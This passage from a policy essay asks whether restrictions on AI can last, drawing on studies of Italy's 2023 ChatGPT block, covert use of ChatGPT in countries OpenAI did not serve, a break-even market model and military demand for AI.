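Italy's 2023 block of ChatGPT is the best-measured case of a government cutting off access to AI. The country's data protection authority imposed the block on April 1 because of privacy concerns and lifted it later that month after OpenAI responded to them. The block was sudden and had nothing to do with how useful ChatGPT was to programmers, so researchers could treat it as a natural experiment. They used timestamped records of each user's activity on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share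 code.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared about 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France. They reported that among Italian users who listed an employer or other organization, releases fell by around 50 percent in the first two business days and then recovered. A release is a finished version of software that a developer makes available to others. In normal times, each of these users has only about a 2.4 percent chance of publishing one on a given day. Broader measures of their activity did not change significantly.

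Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that paper in 2024 with a larger study of more than 36,000 users, which added Spain to the comparison and covered four working days before the block and four after. It found no significant effect on the overall quantity or quality of output. But the chance that an Italian user closed an issue (a bug report or a request for a change) on a given day fell by 0.45 percentage points, or about a third of its usual level. Less experienced users became about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two days, perhaps because ChatGPT had been giving them faulty code or distracting them.

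Over a longer period, the loss of access seems to have done more harm. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the block to four weeks after it ended. They found that losing ChatGPT reduced coding activity by 6.4 percent and the use of new programming languages by 8.4 percent. When ChatGPT came back, knowledge sharing by Italians, such as reviewing other people's code, rose by 9.6 percent. In this study, novices gained the most productivity from access, contrary to what Kreitmeir and Raschky found. Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days is too short to capture work that runs through cycles of design, coding and testing. They may well be right, but a longer study also gives unrelated events in Italy more time to affect the results.

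Programmers would probably lose far more than about 6 percent today if a government cut off all AI. Italy blocked only one product, and Kreitmeir and Raschky note that programmers could still use the coding assistant GitHub Copilot and the chatbots Claude and Bard. AI tools were also much weaker in 2023. Many Italians also got around the block. Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped on the first working day of the block. The number of Italians using hard-to-detect entry points to Tor, a network that hides a user's location, rose by about 9 percent.

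Italy's month-long block of ChatGPT is not evidence either way on whether a restriction on AI can last. A month is too short for closed markets to discourage investment, and the block ended because OpenAI answered the regulator's objections, not because users or investors forced the government to lift it.

### Secret use

Scientists in countries without official access to ChatGPT seem to have used it at least as much as scientists elsewhere. *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024) measured this by training a program to recognize words that early versions of ChatGPT overused, such as "delve". By August 2023, about 12.6 percent of preprints (papers that scientists post online before a journal reviews them) showed signs of ChatGPT. Use was 7.7 percent higher in countries that OpenAI did not serve, including China and Russia.

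The restriction may not have caused the extra use. Scientists who write in a second language have more reason to want help with their English, and many of them live in the countries where OpenAI restricted access. To allow for this, the researchers also compared only Asian countries where English isn't an official language. They again found more use in the restricted countries, so the restriction, at the least, did not work.

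Using AI in secret is therefore more like planting smuggled soybeans than like flying a supersonic airliner. As with the soybeans, though, a product can be widely used without its maker getting paid. OpenAI presumably sold fewer subscriptions in China than if it had offered them there. A ban that many people evade could still reduce a company's earnings considerably, even though plenty of users would want the ban to end.

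Training a leading model is harder to hide than using one, because it requires a very large number of specialized chips, but it is easier to hide than building a nuclear plant. AI Impacts points out that a data center training an AI may be hard to distinguish from one updating a search engine, whereas anyone can see early on that a company is building a reactor. Inspectors would have to know both where the computers were and what they were doing.

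### How much of the market a restriction would have to close

As in the earlier model, a restriction on AI could sustain itself if it reduced the industry's earnings so much that the industry could no longer fight the restriction. Training is the main fixed cost in AI.

Suppose a new model costs $20 billion to train and would bring in $100 billion, after the cost of running it, if every market were open. The company would then earn $80 billion. If restrictions closed a tenth of the market, it would still earn $70 billion. If they closed half, it would earn $30 billion. The model stops being worth training only when the closed share of the market reaches

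1 − (training cost ÷ potential sales) = 1 − 20/100 = 80 percent

If training cost $60 billion and potential sales stayed the same, closing 40 percent of the market would be enough. So restrictions become more powerful if training costs grow faster than sales, and less so if sales grow faster.

A ban in one medium-sized country would fall far short of both thresholds. AI companies would earn slightly less and keep improving their products for everyone else. Businesses in the country with the ban would fall further behind each year, which would give them more reason to oppose it. By contrast, much of the best market for supersonic flight was closed, so nobody financed a better aircraft, and Americans never saw foreigners enjoying a service they lacked.

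*Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that restrictions in one country can still be enough if most of the innovation happens there. American nuclear regulations applied only in the United States, yet the countries that build nuclear plants today still use types of reactor from before 1970. The AI supply chain is also concentrated, since at several stages only one or a few companies in the world can do the most advanced work. If a long pause stopped companies from building larger models, investors and researchers would move to other industries, and progress in algorithms would slow too. The same loop may have kept nuclear power expensive.

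This seems plausible for the most expensive future systems, if the United States restricts them and China does not take over their development. It is much less plausible for models that already exist, because anyone who has a copy of the software can keep using and adapting it. AI Impacts also raises the possibility that companies could develop dangerous systems without selling them widely. Limits on sales would then slow research only if investors stopped paying for it.

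### Governments as customers

We can learn little from either case about technologies that armed forces want. The US overland ban applied only to civil aircraft, and air forces kept flying faster than sound. Insect-resistant maize has no obvious military use, but AI does. Amodei says Anthropic considers it important to supply AI to the intelligence and defense agencies of the United States and its democratic allies.

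Military demand could prevent a restriction on civilian AI from shrinking the industry. If a government paid the $20 billion training cost in the example above for its own purposes, a company could profit from even a small remaining civilian market. Researchers would keep their jobs and the models would keep improving.

A restriction meant to stop development would therefore have to bind governments too. Governments have accepted such limits before but have not always kept to them. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* notes that the Soviet Union signed treaties against biological weapons and then kept developing the weapons. The absence of a market does not show that a treaty is working, because a secret state program sells nothing.

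### Forecasts that remain reasonable

Any attempt to withdraw AI products that millions of people already use will probably meet fierce opposition and weaken within a few years. This forecast assumes only that earnings create pressure, so doubts about the cases of supersonic flight and GM crops don't affect it. It could be wrong if a large part of the public came to want the products gone, or if people had good substitutes for them.

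If a single country bans foreign AI services, many of its people will probably keep using them, as long as they can reach them online and are unlikely to be punished. Its government will face growing pressure to lift the ban while AI keeps improving elsewhere. A block on one product is easier to sustain, especially if the country has a good AI industry of its own.

A limit on systems more capable than any yet on sale has a better chance of lasting. For it to last, governments would have to adopt it before companies earned much from such systems, and the countries that lead in AI would have to take part or be unable to get the chips. Governments would also have to accept the limit for their own armed forces. Meeting all these conditions at once will be hard, and the military one may be the hardest. But if governments met them, the history of supersonic flight and GM crops would give us no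 good reason to expect the limit to collapse just because AI is valuable.

Forecasters should also say how long a delay they mean. Most of the long pauses that AI Impacts found have lasted about 50 years, and the US overland ban may end after little more than that. Barnett and colleagues could be right that nobody can block a very valuable technology forever, but Grace complains that people often treat a delay that can't be permanent as no delay at all. Even Amodei, who calls stopping AI or substantially slowing it "fundamentally untenable", thinks holding back authoritarian countries for a few years would give democracies time to build AI more carefully.
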